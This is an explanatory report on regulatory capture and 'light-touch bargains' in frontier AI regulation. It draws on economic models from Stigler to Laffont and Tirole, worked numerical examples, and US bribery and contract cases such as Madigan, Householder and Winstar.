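# Regulatory capture and bargains for lighter rules in frontier AI

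## What is regulatory capture, and what would count as a light-touch bargain?

In December 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told members of Congress that President Trump had asked for 50 percent of the proceeds from selling the company's H200 chips to China. Huang said he had countered with 15 percent and they had settled on 25. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that the government licensed Nvidia to ship the chips in return for the money.

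Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers produces policy that goes against the public interest. A light-touch bargain is one arrangement that can lead to it. In an explicit or tacit exchange, companies give a government or its officials something of value and receive weaker, later or less strictly enforced rules. The Nvidia deal concerned an export control, a rule about who may buy American chips, rather than the safety of AI models, but a government could make the same kind of deal over safety rules. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have money, shares and political support to offer, and many governments are still deciding how strictly to regulate them.

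### From acquired rules to missing ones

The academic idea of regulatory capture owes most to George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Only the state can lawfully compel people, and an industry can use that power in four ways: to get cash subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products, or fix prices. In return, it gives political parties votes and resources, such as campaign money, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. One of his examples comes from the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound payload if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one, even though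 the number of stations a truck serves does not affect road wear.

Stigler's claim was stronger than his evidence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he tested it on only two kinds of rule, truck limits and occupational licences, and that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". He found looser truck limits in states with longer rail hauls, and concluded that railroads objected less where trucks threatened them less. However, thinly populated states would tend to have both longer hauls and less danger from heavy trucks, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set similar limits. He also assumed that rules that benefit an industry harm everyone else, although some rules benefit both.

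In most of Stigler's examples, an industry wants more regulation. Later scholars widened the concept to include firms that want less, such as a company hoping to escape a safety test. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where organised firms make rules, or their enforcement, weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. One of their examples is preemption, in which a federal law or ruling overrides state laws on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss also suggest that firms may find it easier to unite behind weaker rules than behind barriers to entry, because lower costs help nearly all of them while a barrier helps some at the expense of others.

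They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the rule. A testing law with a generous loophole could be weakly captured and still worth keeping.

The older meaning survives in arguments about AI, where "capture" often means large companies backing strict rules to shut out small ones. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses the word this way when he warns that the biggest technology firms will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. Both fears can be reasonable, but they lead to opposite remedies, so it matters which one a speaker means.

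### Two conditions, and what they leave out

This report uses the definition of regulatory capture in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which has two conditions. First, a policy outcome must go against the public interest. The paper's examples include rules too weak to protect people, rules that an agency does not enforce against particular companies, an agency without the funds to do its job, and a poor federal policy that preempts state policies. Second, industry influence must have produced that outcome through an identifiable mechanism. The paper lists fifteen mechanisms, including lobbying, campaign donations and the funding of academics.

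The first condition keeps useful expert advice from being counted as capture. Companies know things about their models that regulators need to know, and the public loses nothing if a developer's engineers persuade an agency to drop a test that doesn't measure anything. Companies also don't always dominate the supply of evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources that each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. This is evidence against the view that companies overwhelm regulators with studies, at least in public comments. We can infer little from it about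 private meetings or about which comments changed a rule.

The second condition excludes policies that help an industry but that the industry did not bring about. A government might drop safety rules because its own officials fear losing a technological race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a nation must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race. If officials reached that view by themselves, the policy may be bad, but it is not capture. In practice, it is hard to tell whether officials reached the view themselves or took it from industry, because companies make the same argument to the officials who then repeat it.

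Carpenter and Moss also require both intent and action by the industry, since firms can benefit from coincidence, mistakes, or a rule that simply serves the public well. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that an agency that inspects firms with good records less often may look friendly to them when it is only using its inspectors' time sensibly. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, defines "corporate capture" more broadly, as a process by which regulation and public bodies come to act for corporations rather than people, and its mapping covers control of the public narrative as well as of rules. It found 249 cases fitting capture patterns in 100 articles. Many of those may be real instances of influence, but influence over a narrative does not by itself meet the first condition, a harmful policy.

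### Transfer, concession and linkage

A light-touch bargain has three parts. One is the transfer, which is what the companies give: money, equity, a share of sales, campaign support or a promise. Nvidia gave a share of sales. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times story that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has floated having leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds. A sovereign or public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that holds shares for the benefit of citizens. So far the transfer has only been proposed, and no exchange has been completed.

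The concession is what the government gives: a rule dropped, weakened, delayed, overridden or left unenforced.

A light-touch bargain over frontier AI could affect five kinds of safety rule. Reporting rules require a developer to disclose what its models can do, how it manages their risks, and any serious incidents. Testing rules make it check whether a model could, say, help an amateur carry out a cyberattack. Audits have outsiders examine the company's work. Release approval would stop a company from launching a model until an agency agreed, as with new medicines. Liability makes the company pay for harm its model has caused. Articles 53 and 55 of the European Union's AI Act contain versions of the first two, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that a Code of Practice published in July 2025 details how to comply with them. A government can soften any of the five without repealing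 it, for example by raising the size at which a model falls under the rule or by letting the company choose its own auditor.

Linkage means that the transfer is a reason for the concession. It need not be the only reason, and the payment can come afterwards, since an official can act in the expectation of later support. Linkage was explicit in the Nvidia case, where the licence came in return for payment, but it is usually harder to see. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that a fund holding AI shares may serve to protect the companies against regulation and competition. This conjecture about linkage could well be right, but it would not be confirmed just because a government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and had weak safety rules.

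None of the three parts covers harm. A bargain is capture only if it also leaves the public worse off, and some bargains might not. For example, a government could give up a pointless reporting form in exchange for something valuable. People can agree on the facts of an exchange but disagree about whether it does harm. According to Huang, Trump saw the chip sales as an opportunity for the United States. The restrictions existed because officials feared that advanced chips would strengthen China's military. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said the buyers approved for nearly 580,000 H200s included firms that the US government designates as Chinese military companies. Whether the deal counts as capture depends on how one weighs the revenue and the trade against that risk.

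Conversely, much capture involves no bargain. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes that capture need not involve corruption and often works through superior expertise, control of the agenda, or the "revolving door" of staff moving between companies and agencies. For example, a regulator can come to think like the industry after years of friendly conversation, without trading anything.

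### Payments that resemble a bargain

A bribe goes to an official personally in exchange for an official act, and it is a crime. A bribe for a weaker safety rule would count as a light-touch bargain, as would many exchanges that are not bribes. Nvidia's payments go to the government, and both sides have discussed them openly. Wei and colleagues group bribes with donations and gifts, but set bribes aside as illegal and less relevant to the United States.

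By itself, a campaign gift is only a transfer of money. So is a gift to a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, and the money may then help those politicians win without changing anyone's mind.

Taxes and user fees differ from a bargain because a company owes them whether or not the rules become lighter. Taxes are due under general law. User fees, which regulated companies pay to fund the agency overseeing them, are due whether the agency approves or rejects the product. Either could become part of a bargain if companies agreed to pay on condition that the rules became lighter, for example by negotiating an agency's standards together with its budget.

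A legal settlement resolves a dispute about past conduct and leaves the rule in force. If the government also promised not to enforce the rule in future, that promise would be a concession.

Ordinary lobbying gives officials arguments and information. It is the hardest practice to distinguish from a bargain, partly because information is valuable to a busy legislator, and partly because the company that sends the lobbyist may also be giving the legislator money. Persuasion alone is not a bargain, but it can be capture if a company misleads an agency about a risk and the agency writes a bad rule as a result.

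### Four invented cases

Suppose a governor has promised to repeal a state law requiring audits of AI developers. A developer then gives $2 million to her re-election campaign, and a month later she signs the repeal. Despite the timing, this is not a bargain, because she had committed to the repeal before the money arrived. It would be a bargain if she had been wavering and the donation persuaded her to keep her promise, or if she had made the promise in the hope of being paid for it. Now suppose instead that the developer had funded the campaign that first put her in office, simply because it liked her views. That would not be a bargain either, but the repeal might still be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, since industry money would have helped bring about a harmful policy.

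In another state, a senator proposes a bill that would require outside testing of frontier models. Three developers publicly pledge to test the models themselves and publish the results, and the senator withdraws the bill, saying the pledge makes it unnecessary. This is a light-touch bargain, even though it involves no money. The transfer is a voluntary commitment, a company's public promise to a government that carries no legal penalty if broken. The concession is the withdrawn bill, which is a small one if the bill had no chance of passing anyway. The senator has stated the linkage herself. Whether this is capture depends on what the companies do next and how good the bill was.

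In a third case, which happens entirely in public, AI companies drop their opposition to a 2 percent tax on their revenue, and in return Congress passes a single national safety standard that preempts state laws. All three parts are present. If the national standard is as demanding as the state laws it replaces, the public gains some revenue and loses little protection, so this is not capture. If the standard requires almost nothing, the deal looks like corrosive capture, even with the tax. Carpenter and Moss would be more hesitant to call a vote in Congress capture than the same change made quietly inside an agency, because voters can hold legislators to account. The tax revenue should also be counted as a public benefit, although it does not make a dangerous model safer.

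Finally, suppose a company donates $20 million to a president's favourite project, and his administration still adopts the strict testing rule the company had hoped to stop. The company has made a transfer but received no concession, so this is neither a bargain nor capture, whatever the company intended. Stigler wrote that not every large industry can get what it wants. But a concession has to be measured against the rule the company would have faced without the donation. If the first draft was stricter, the company may have received a concession after all. Or officials may have threatened a ruinous rule, taken the donation, and left the old rules as they were. That would be rent extraction, in which officials threaten costly rules in order to be paid for not imposing them, and a company might pay a great deal just to keep the existing rules.

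## Why would companies pay for lighter rules, and why would a government accept?

Suppose that dropping a safety rule would save five AI developers a total of $10 billion but expose everyone else to a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $3 trillion. The expected harm is 1 percent of $3 trillion, or $30 billion. Society would be $20 billion worse off overall, so a government that cared only about the public would keep the rule. These numbers are invented, but they help to compare six economic models of why a government might drop the rule anyway.

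### Small groups with large stakes

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked which groups manage to act together. In the example, each developer stands to gain $2 billion on average, while the expected harm comes to about $88 for each of 340 million Americans. A developer would have reason to fund a $100 million lobbying campaign even if the other four contributed nothing. No citizen would spend that much to save $88. Each citizen would also benefit from a campaign to keep the rule whether or not she helped, so she has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

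Olson's argument explains who lobbies, but not how officials respond. Large groups also organise more often than it predicts, as American consumer groups did in the 1970s.

Stigler used Olson's reasoning to describe a market for regulation, in which industries buy from political parties. He thought a representative would certainly vote against harmful favours if she could count on re-election. But if she refuses ten large industries, they will work to elect someone more obliging, and most voters will never learn what she refused. A traveller chooses between train and plane every time she travels, whereas a voter chooses every few years between parties that each stand for hundreds of policies, so studying any one policy is rarely worth her time. Elections therefore reflect strong preferences and filter out weak ones, even when the weak ones add up to more.

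Stigler also argued that industries usually ask for protection from new rivals rather than for cash because cash would attract newcomers who would share it. Lighter safety rules have the same drawback, since any new developer can benefit from them too. They are worth paying for mainly where few newcomers are likely, and an established company may even prefer strict rules that keep newcomers out.

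The main problem with this theory is that governments imposed a lot of regulation that industries fought. Sam Peltzman, a former student of Stigler's, points out in an essay quoted on the blog Conversable Economist that the affected industries always resisted the environmental, worker-safety and product-safety rules that spread around the time Stigler was writing. Another problem, noted in *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025), is that the market approach explains little about exactly how interest groups influence regulators.

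### Officials who need both sides

Peltzman had already revised the theory in 1976 by giving voters more weight. In his model, an official wants support from both the industry and the public, and keeps loosening a rule as long as each step wins more support than it loses. Dropping a duplicate form pleases companies, and no voter minds. Ending safety tests altogether would alarm many more people. The official will usually stop somewhere in between, so the five developers might get their rule delayed by a year, or confined to the largest models, instead of repealed.

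The balance can also shift. Peltzman recalls in ProMarket, a magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that in 1971, while on the staff of President Nixon's economic advisers, he worked on a plan to bring more competition to trucking and railroads. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, summoned the group and told them to kill it. Most members had truckers and a branch of the truckers' union in their districts, and the lobbying had frightened them. A few years later Ford was president and wanted a deregulation bill on his desk within 18 months. Within five years Congress had enacted every item on the 1971 agenda. Inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the government was spending billions on bankrupt railroads.

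This flexibility is also the model's weakness, because almost any outcome fits. Whether the industry wins or loses, one can conclude afterward that officials cared more about the winning side's support. Predicting the outcome would require knowing in advance how many votes a given concession would lose. Peltzman also concedes that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins and ends, and that capture theory is better at explaining what happens once an agency exists. This gap matters for frontier AI because governments are still writing many of the rules.

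### The price of a concession

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman put a price on the official's choice. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, which appeared in its final form in 1994, modelled how industries obtain tariffs. Each lobby tells the government how much it will contribute under each possible policy. The government then picks the policy that maximises

G = aW + C

Here *W* is society's total welfare, including the companies' profits, *C* is total contributions, and *a* is the weight the government puts on a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. A government will accept a harmful policy only if the contributions are at least *a* times the loss of welfare.

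In the example, lighter rules reduce welfare by $20 billion. A government that puts a weight of 0.2 on welfare counts this as a loss of $4 billion in contributions, so it will accept any payment above that. The companies would pay up to $10 billion. They will pay barely more than $4 billion if they can make a final offer, and $7 billion if the two sides split the gains evenly. A deal is possible only if the weight is below 0.5. At a weight of 1, for example, the government would need $20 billion. This assumes that both sides keep their word, although no court would enforce the agreement.

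The deal also depends on the people at risk being unorganised, which is Olson's point. If they could form a lobby, they would offer up to $30 billion to keep the rule and easily outbid the companies. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, show that if every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, the model's outcome is free trade, because the lobbies' combined interests then match society's.

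Goldberg and Maggi also estimated the weight for the United States, using its non-tariff trade barriers in 1983. Expressed as shares, their estimate was about 0.98 for welfare and 0.02 for contributions, so a dollar of welfare counted about 49 times as much as a dollar of contributions. At that weight, the government in the example would demand $980 billion for a concession worth $10 billion. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga, in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, estimated weights for 54 countries from tariffs between 1988 and 2000. They found 0.06 for Nepal, 0.17 for Ethiopia and 0.25 for Malawi, while the countries with weights above 10 were mostly rich. The example's weight of 0.2 is therefore in the range estimated for very poor countries. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the US government would not accept the deal.

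These estimates may be misleading. The method infers a government's motives from its trade barriers, so a country with low barriers will appear to care a great deal about welfare. In *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) simulated a simpler world in which organised industries received protection whenever imports surged. When they applied the standard method to the simulated data, they got estimates consistent with Grossman and Helpman's model, so the usual test may be weaker evidence for that model than economists had thought.

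The weight a government puts on welfare may also differ from one issue to another. Gawande and colleagues found that governments give welfare more weight where more of the population is informed, and less where advertising is better at swaying uninformed voters, because politicians then need more money. If that holds within a country as well as between countries, a government could give welfare a lot of weight when setting a tariff that newspapers cover, but be much cheaper to influence on a technical testing standard.

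### What the agency knows

Grossman and Helpman treat the government as one decision-maker who knows what each policy would do. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, split it into an agency and Congress. In their model, a monopoly knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress doesn't, and relies on an expert agency that sometimes finds out. The agency cannot invent evidence, but it can hide what it found and report that it found nothing. A low-cost firm gains when the agency does this, because Congress then pays it more than it needs.

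The firm is therefore willing to reward the agency for silence, perhaps with future jobs rather than cash. Giving an official a dollar's worth of such favours costs the firm more than a dollar. To prevent this, Congress has to reward the agency for honest reporting at least as much as the firm could reward it for silence.

The same reasoning applies to a developer whose new model might be dangerous. Suppose an honest test report would cost the developer $500 million in delays, and giving the testers a dollar of benefit costs it two dollars. It could offer them benefits worth up to $250 million, so Congress would have to make honesty worth at least that much to them. No legislature will pay civil servants such bonuses. But Laffont and Tirole also show that Congress can reduce the firm's stake, the amount it gains from silence. In their model, Congress ties payment more closely to the costs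 the firm reports, so a firm with secretly low costs has less to gain. This also gives the firm less reason to be efficient, so the possibility of capture makes regulation worse even if nobody pays a bribe.

Their model also implies that a group's power depends on what it wants as well as how much it will pay. A group can pay the agency to stay silent, but consumers who want the truth reported don't need to pay, so the threat of their influence doesn't change the rules. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), the published version, concludes that interest groups have more power when they want inefficient regulation, which goes with a large gap between what the industry knows and what Congress knows.

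Pressure from an opposing group can also raise a firm's profit. Laffont and Tirole add environmentalists who want the firm to produce less. The environmentalists gain when the agency hides the firm's high costs from Congress, because a high-cost firm produces less when Congress is uninformed. Congress limits this gain by asking for more output when it is uninformed, but those terms also let a low-cost firm keep more profit. A low-cost firm's profit therefore rises as the environmentalists become stronger. AI safety groups would usually want a dangerous test result published, so they are unlikely to help developers in this way.

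The model's weak point is its assumption that Congress cares only about social welfare. Laffont and Tirole call this an oversimplification, since members of Congress face the same interest groups as the agency. If legislators also want the developers' money, they may not want to reward an honest agency.

### When the official starts the trade

In the models so far, the industry approaches the government with an offer. Fred McChesney, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that officials often make the first move. His *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined* (2002) gives the example of a proposed $1 tax on a six-pack of beer. Revenue from the tax would go to the Treasury, but if brewers pay members of Congress to drop the proposal, the money goes to the members' campaigns. A politician can therefore gain more from threatening a costly law than from passing it. This is called rent extraction,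 and legislators have names for such proposals, such as "milker bills" and "fetcher bills".

McChesney describes how Representative Jim Leach introduced a bill in 1987 to reduce speculation in financial futures. A colleague from Illinois told him it was becoming a classic fetcher, meaning a bill that draws political contributions from the industry it threatens. Cardiss Collins, also of Illinois, was one of the first members to defend the traders. She had received $24,500 from the industry's political committees.

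In this model, politicians can more easily press a group for money if it is organised. McChesney imagines a tax of $1 on each of 285 million Americans. If everyone paid 25 cents to stop it, each member of Congress would receive about $133,000, but collecting the quarters would cost at least as much as they were worth. The National Rifle Association, by contrast, has already collected money from gun owners, so politicians can threaten to pass gun laws and deal with a single organisation. Five AI developers would be even easier to approach.

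In the Leach case, the money went to an opponent of the bill rather than to its author. D. Eric Schansberg raises this problem in a review of McChesney's book *Money for Nothing* for the Independent Institute, asking why a politician would threaten gun control if the donations go to colleagues who oppose it. Schansberg also asks why companies that know they are being squeezed don't fund challengers, and whether the threats are credible when carrying them out could cost votes. These objections suggest that pure extortion works best where one official can both make the threat and withdraw it, as a president or an agency head sometimes can.

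McChesney regards payments to avoid a harmful law as beneficial on the whole, since the law would have done more damage than the payments. But this reasoning applies only if the law is harmful. In the example, an official could propose the safety rule purely to attract donations, and the companies would still pay up to $10 billion to stop it. The public would then lose $30 billion worth of protection, because the rule would have been beneficial whatever the official's motives.

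His argument also helps explain why political donations look so small beside the favours they supposedly buy. A price reflects the value of the last unit sold, not of everything sold, which is why water is cheap even though people cannot live without it. Similarly, a lobby needs to win over only the last few undecided legislators, so small donations are weak evidence that no bargain took place.

### Paying the public instead

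Suppose the companies offer their money to the public, perhaps through a public wealth fund. They will pay at most $10 billion, which cannot compensate people for $30 billion of expected harm. An informed public would refuse, just as Stigler expected voters to reject the oil import quotas of his day in a direct and informed vote. Officials accept such deals because they receive the payment while other people bear most of the harm.

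The public might still accept if it underestimated the risk. If people believed the chance of disaster was 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent, the expected harm would look like $3 billion, and a $5 billion payment would seem generous. Each American would receive about $15 for accepting an expected harm of $88 that they believed was $9.

Officials can make the same mistake, and that mistake matters more than how much they want the money. The table shows how the example changes with different weights on public welfare.

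| Weight on public welfare | Payment needed if officials believe the chance is 1% | Highest believed chance at which a deal is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $4 billion | 2% |
| 1 | $20 billion | 0.67% |
| 10 | $200 billion | 0.37% |
| 49 | $980 billion | 0.34% |

At the weight Goldberg and Maggi estimated for the United States, the companies could not afford to buy the concession from officials who believed the true figure. But if officials believed the chance was below a third of a percent, they would think lighter rules benefited society and would drop the rule without payment. A company facing such a government would do better to spend its money on arguments about risk than on donations.

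Experience does little to correct such errors when the harm is rare. If the chance of a disaster is 1 percent a year, the probability of getting through ten years without one is about 90 percent, and at 0.1 percent a year it is about 99 percent. Ten years without a disaster are therefore very weak evidence of which figure is right, although they will look like proof to anyone who wanted lighter rules. The companies' savings are visible every year, and the official who agreed to the deal will probably have left office before anything goes wrong. Developers also have a reason to discount the danger. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so most of a $3 trillion loss would fall on other people.

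A public that understood the risk perfectly might also accept, if most of the harm fell on foreigners or later generations. If present-day voters would bear only a fifth of the expected harm, or $6 billion, a payment of $8 billion would leave them better off, and the companies would still gain $2 billion. Foreigners and later generations, who had no vote, would bear the other $24 billion.

### How well the models fit frontier AI

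Olson's condition fits frontier AI well, because there are few developers and each has a great deal at stake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator partly because these companies could have so much political influence. Its proposed remedy, private governance, is open to dispute, but the concern follows from the size and number of the firms.

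Expertise is also scarce. Dickinson cites a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise, made worse by salaries that cannot compete with the industry's. This complicates Laffont and Tirole's account, because an agency that finds out little has little to hide. If Congress gave the testers too small a budget to run a test, a developer that wanted the result kept secret might not need to influence them. The agency may also depend on the companies for technical advice, which Dickinson notes is entangled with their self-interest.

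The assumption that all companies in an industry want the same rules fits much less well. Developers are rivals, and some have supported safety laws that others opposed. Suppose that $3 billion of the harm in the example would fall on a sixth developer, which has already invested in meeting the strict rule and would lose its advantage if the rule were relaxed. It would offer up to $3 billion to keep the rule, raising the price of the concession from $4 billion to $7 billion. The other five could still afford that, but not if the sixth stood to lose more than $6 billion. Disagreement between companies therefore makes a bargain more expensive, but prevents it only when the dissenters would lose a lot.

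People follow AI and worry about it more than they do a subject like truck weights. That should make a concession lose more votes in Peltzman's model and increase the weight the government gives to public welfare in Grossman and Helpman's. But a voter can worry about AI without knowing whether a law's computing threshold should be ten times higher. Public attention therefore probably protects a safety law better against open repeal than against a change in its definitions.

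## Could the two sides make such a bargain last, and would it be legal?

Suppose the five developers in the earlier example agree to pay $7 billion to have a rule dropped, which will save them $10 billion over ten years. If they pay first, officials can bring the rule back two years later, when the developers have saved only $2 billion. If the government drops the rule first, the developers can refuse to pay. Neither side can sue over an unwritten promise. Both would gain from the deal, but neither can bind itself to carry it out, which economists call a commitment problem.

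The citizens who would bear the $30 billion of expected harm take no part in this bargain, so they are better off if developers and officials can't trust each other to keep it. Such commitment problems are usually bad for everyone. *The Political Coase Theorem* tests the theorem that if nothing hinders bargaining, people will agree on efficient policies whoever has the power. In its laboratory experiment, participants did better as a group when they had more ways to bind themselves to their promises.

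### Keeping a deal without a contract

Repeated dealing can replace a contract. Suppose lighter rules save the companies $1 billion a year, and they pay $600 million at the end of each year. If they skip a payment, they keep $600 million but lose a net gain of $400 million in every later year. If the deal has a probability *p* of surviving from one year to the next, those later gains are worth, ignoring interest,

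$400 million × p / (1 − p)

At a probability of 0.9 this comes to $3.6 billion, and at 0.5 it comes to $400 million. The companies break even at 0.6, so they will pay in the first case but not in the second.

Smaller instalments make the deal more likely to last. If the companies pay $50 million a month and officials can respond within a month, the companies save only $50 million by skipping a payment. Even a deal with a 50 percent chance of surviving the year is then worth about $560 million in later gains.

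A scheme in Illinois worked much like this for eight years. The Seventh Circuit, in *United States of America v. Michael J. Madigan* (2026), upheld the bribery convictions of Michael Madigan, Speaker of the state's House for over three decades. Between 2011 and 2019, the electricity company Commonwealth Edison (ComEd) sent more than $1.3 million through intermediaries to five of his associates, mostly at $4,000 or $5,000 a month, for little or no work. It also gave contracts worth over $1.8 million to a law firm founded by one of his fundraisers. In exchange, Madigan supported laws that made the company's rates more predictable and favourable. When ComEd tried to cut the law firm's hours in 2016, a go-between warned its chief executive that this would "provoke a reaction from our Friend", and the company renewed the contract.

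Officials can also grant the concession in instalments. Madigan's office insisted on an expiry date in the 2011 rate law, so ComEd had to keep returning to the legislature. ComEd won extensions in 2014 and 2016, and by 2019 it wanted a permanent version, which would have deprived Madigan of much of his leverage.

An official who approves each shipment of chips or each new model can likewise withhold the next approval if a company stops paying. Case-by-case approval also lets the official favour only the companies that pay. The drawback for a company is that the official's successor can withhold approvals too.

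Owning equity gives the government a financial reason to stay lenient. If it owned 5 percent of the developers, a rule that reduced their value by $10 billion would cost it $500 million. That is far less than the $30 billion of expected harm, but the loss would appear in the fund's accounts immediately, whereas nobody can point to a disaster that a rule prevented. A share of sales has a similar effect, because the government would lose that income if it banned the sales.

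A statute gives a company the most security, since a new president cannot repeal it alone. But once it passes, officials have less to withhold if the company stops paying. They would therefore want most of the money before it passes, or a statute with an expiry date, like Madigan's.

### What breaks a deal

Officials can raise the price after a company has committed itself. The Sixth Circuit, in *United States v. Householder* (2025), describes how FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility with two failing nuclear plants, pledged $1 million to Larry Householder's bid to become Speaker of the Ohio House. It paid in four instalments in 2017, through a non-profit that did not have to disclose its donors. Householder became Speaker in January 2019. While the bailout bill was pending, his strategist told the company to fire its media consultant and send the money to the non-profit if it expected continued support,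 and the company sent about $15 million. The legislature passed the $1.3 billion bailout in July, and opponents immediately began collecting signatures for a referendum to repeal it. FirstEnergy and its affiliates then spent about $38 million more to stop them, bringing the total to almost $60 million.

The referendum also shows how people outside a deal can threaten it. Householder had his staff draft a replacement law that described the bailout as a tax, because Ohio voters cannot repeal taxes by referendum. Elections are a more regular threat. FirstEnergy had failed to get a bailout from the previous Speaker, and it had to help elect a slate of representatives to get one from Householder. Few politicians stay in power as long as Madigan did, and a bargain with a president can outlast his term only if his successor keeps to it.

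Other authorities may not cooperate either. In 2012 the Illinois agency that set electricity rates disputed the wording of ComEd's new law, which reduced the company's expected revenue by $40 million to $50 million a year until the legislature clarified it. An AI developer with an ally in the White House would still face state legislatures and the European Union. Congress could preempt state laws, but it cannot repeal European law.

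Each developer could also try to benefit from lighter rules without paying for them. In the earlier example, the government would accept just over $4 billion, or about $800 million from each of the five developers. A developer that refused to pay would still save $2 billion under the lighter rules. If three refused, the other two would have to pay at least $2 billion each, which is everything they stood to gain. Officials can avoid this by exempting companies individually, but a company left out then has a reason to complain to a journalist or a court.

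A secret deal also depends on everyone who knows about it. ComEd's new chief executive in 2018 was a former federal prosecutor, and participants in the scheme worried that he would refuse to renew the intermediary's contract. The contract continued, but one of the company's executives was helping investigators. His cooperation became public in 2019, before the legislature could pass the permanent rate law.

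An accident can end even a written bargain. In the early 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan associations, known as thrifts, failed, and the federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close them all. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), regulators persuaded healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones by relaxing the capital rules, which set how large a cushion a thrift must hold against losses. If an acquirer took on a thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by $100 million, for example, it could record the gap as an intangible asset called "supervisory goodwill" and count it towards the cushion. By 1988 the insurance fund was insolvent by more than $50 billion, and the next year Congress banned the practice. Regulators had seized and liquidated two of the three thrifts whose lawsuits reached the Supreme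 Court.

### Can a government sell a promise not to regulate?

Seven of the nine justices agreed that the government had broken its contracts with the thrifts and owed them damages. The thrifts did not ask for an exemption from the new law, and they did not get one. Under the contracts, Congress could still change the rules, but the government had to pay for the consequences.

Courts presume that a government keeps its power to regulate unless a contract surrenders it "in unmistakable terms", as the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar* explains. Four justices thought this doctrine did not apply to the thrifts, because paying damages would not stop Congress from regulating. Three others thought it did apply but found the promise to the thrifts clear enough.

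A frontier developer therefore probably could not use a contract to exempt itself from future safety laws, but it might be able to secure compensation for the cost of complying with them. Suppose an agency promised to cover a developer's costs under any new testing rule. Congress could still pass the rule, but if compliance cost the developer $2 billion, taxpayers might owe it that much, which would give legislators a strong reason to hesitate. The agency would need legal authority to make such a promise, as the Supreme Court found the thrift regulators had. A tacit understanding would not protect the developer in this way because there would be no contract to enforce.

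Federal law also limits what an agency can gain from a deal. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury, unless another law provides otherwise. Congress then decides how to spend it. An AI testing agency could not offer a developer an easier test in return for $50 million towards the agency's budget, unless Congress had allowed it to keep such payments, as it does with some user fees.

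This removes one motive for an agency, but a president may be happy to raise money for the Treasury and take the credit. The Act also doesn't cover a gift to a private foundation or a political committee, because that money never belongs to the government. Whether a president may charge for an export licence at all is a separate question of export law.

### When a payment is a bribe

The main federal bribery statute makes it a crime for a public official to accept anything of value in return for being influenced in an "official act". The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted that phrase narrowly in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). Robert McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia, had accepted loans and gifts from a businessman and arranged meetings for him. The justices unanimously threw out his convictions, holding that an official act must involve a formal exercise of government power on something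 specific, so setting up a meeting, hosting an event or making a phone call is not enough. SCOTUSblog's *McDonnell v. United States* adds that the matter must be pending before a public official or be one that someone could legally bring before an official.

Signing a repeal, granting a licence or voting against a testing bill would meet this definition, and pressing another official to act can also count. A general promise to be friendly to the industry is probably too vague. A company that pays for a private dinner with the official in charge of AI policy has not necessarily bought an official act, even if the dinner changes the policy.

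Appeals judges disagree about how specific the promise must be. Some require the official to have a particular matter in mind when taking the money, while others would convict an official who promises to help whenever the chance arises. The Seventh Circuit did not have to choose between these views in Madigan's case, because ComEd's struggle to control its rates was specific enough, even though the help spanned eight years and several bills. An understanding that a politician would block mandatory model testing, whatever bill it appeared in, might be specific enough too.

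Prosecutors did not need a signed or spoken agreement. In one recording used as evidence against Madigan, a lobbyist predicted how he would react if the payments stopped: "I don't have to do anything for you." The lobbyist added that Madigan would never say this aloud. The money also did not have to reach Madigan himself, because the statute covers payments for the benefit of any person. The Supreme Court declined to review his case in December 2026, ABC News reported in *Supreme Court declines to review case of disgraced Illinois political leader* (2026).

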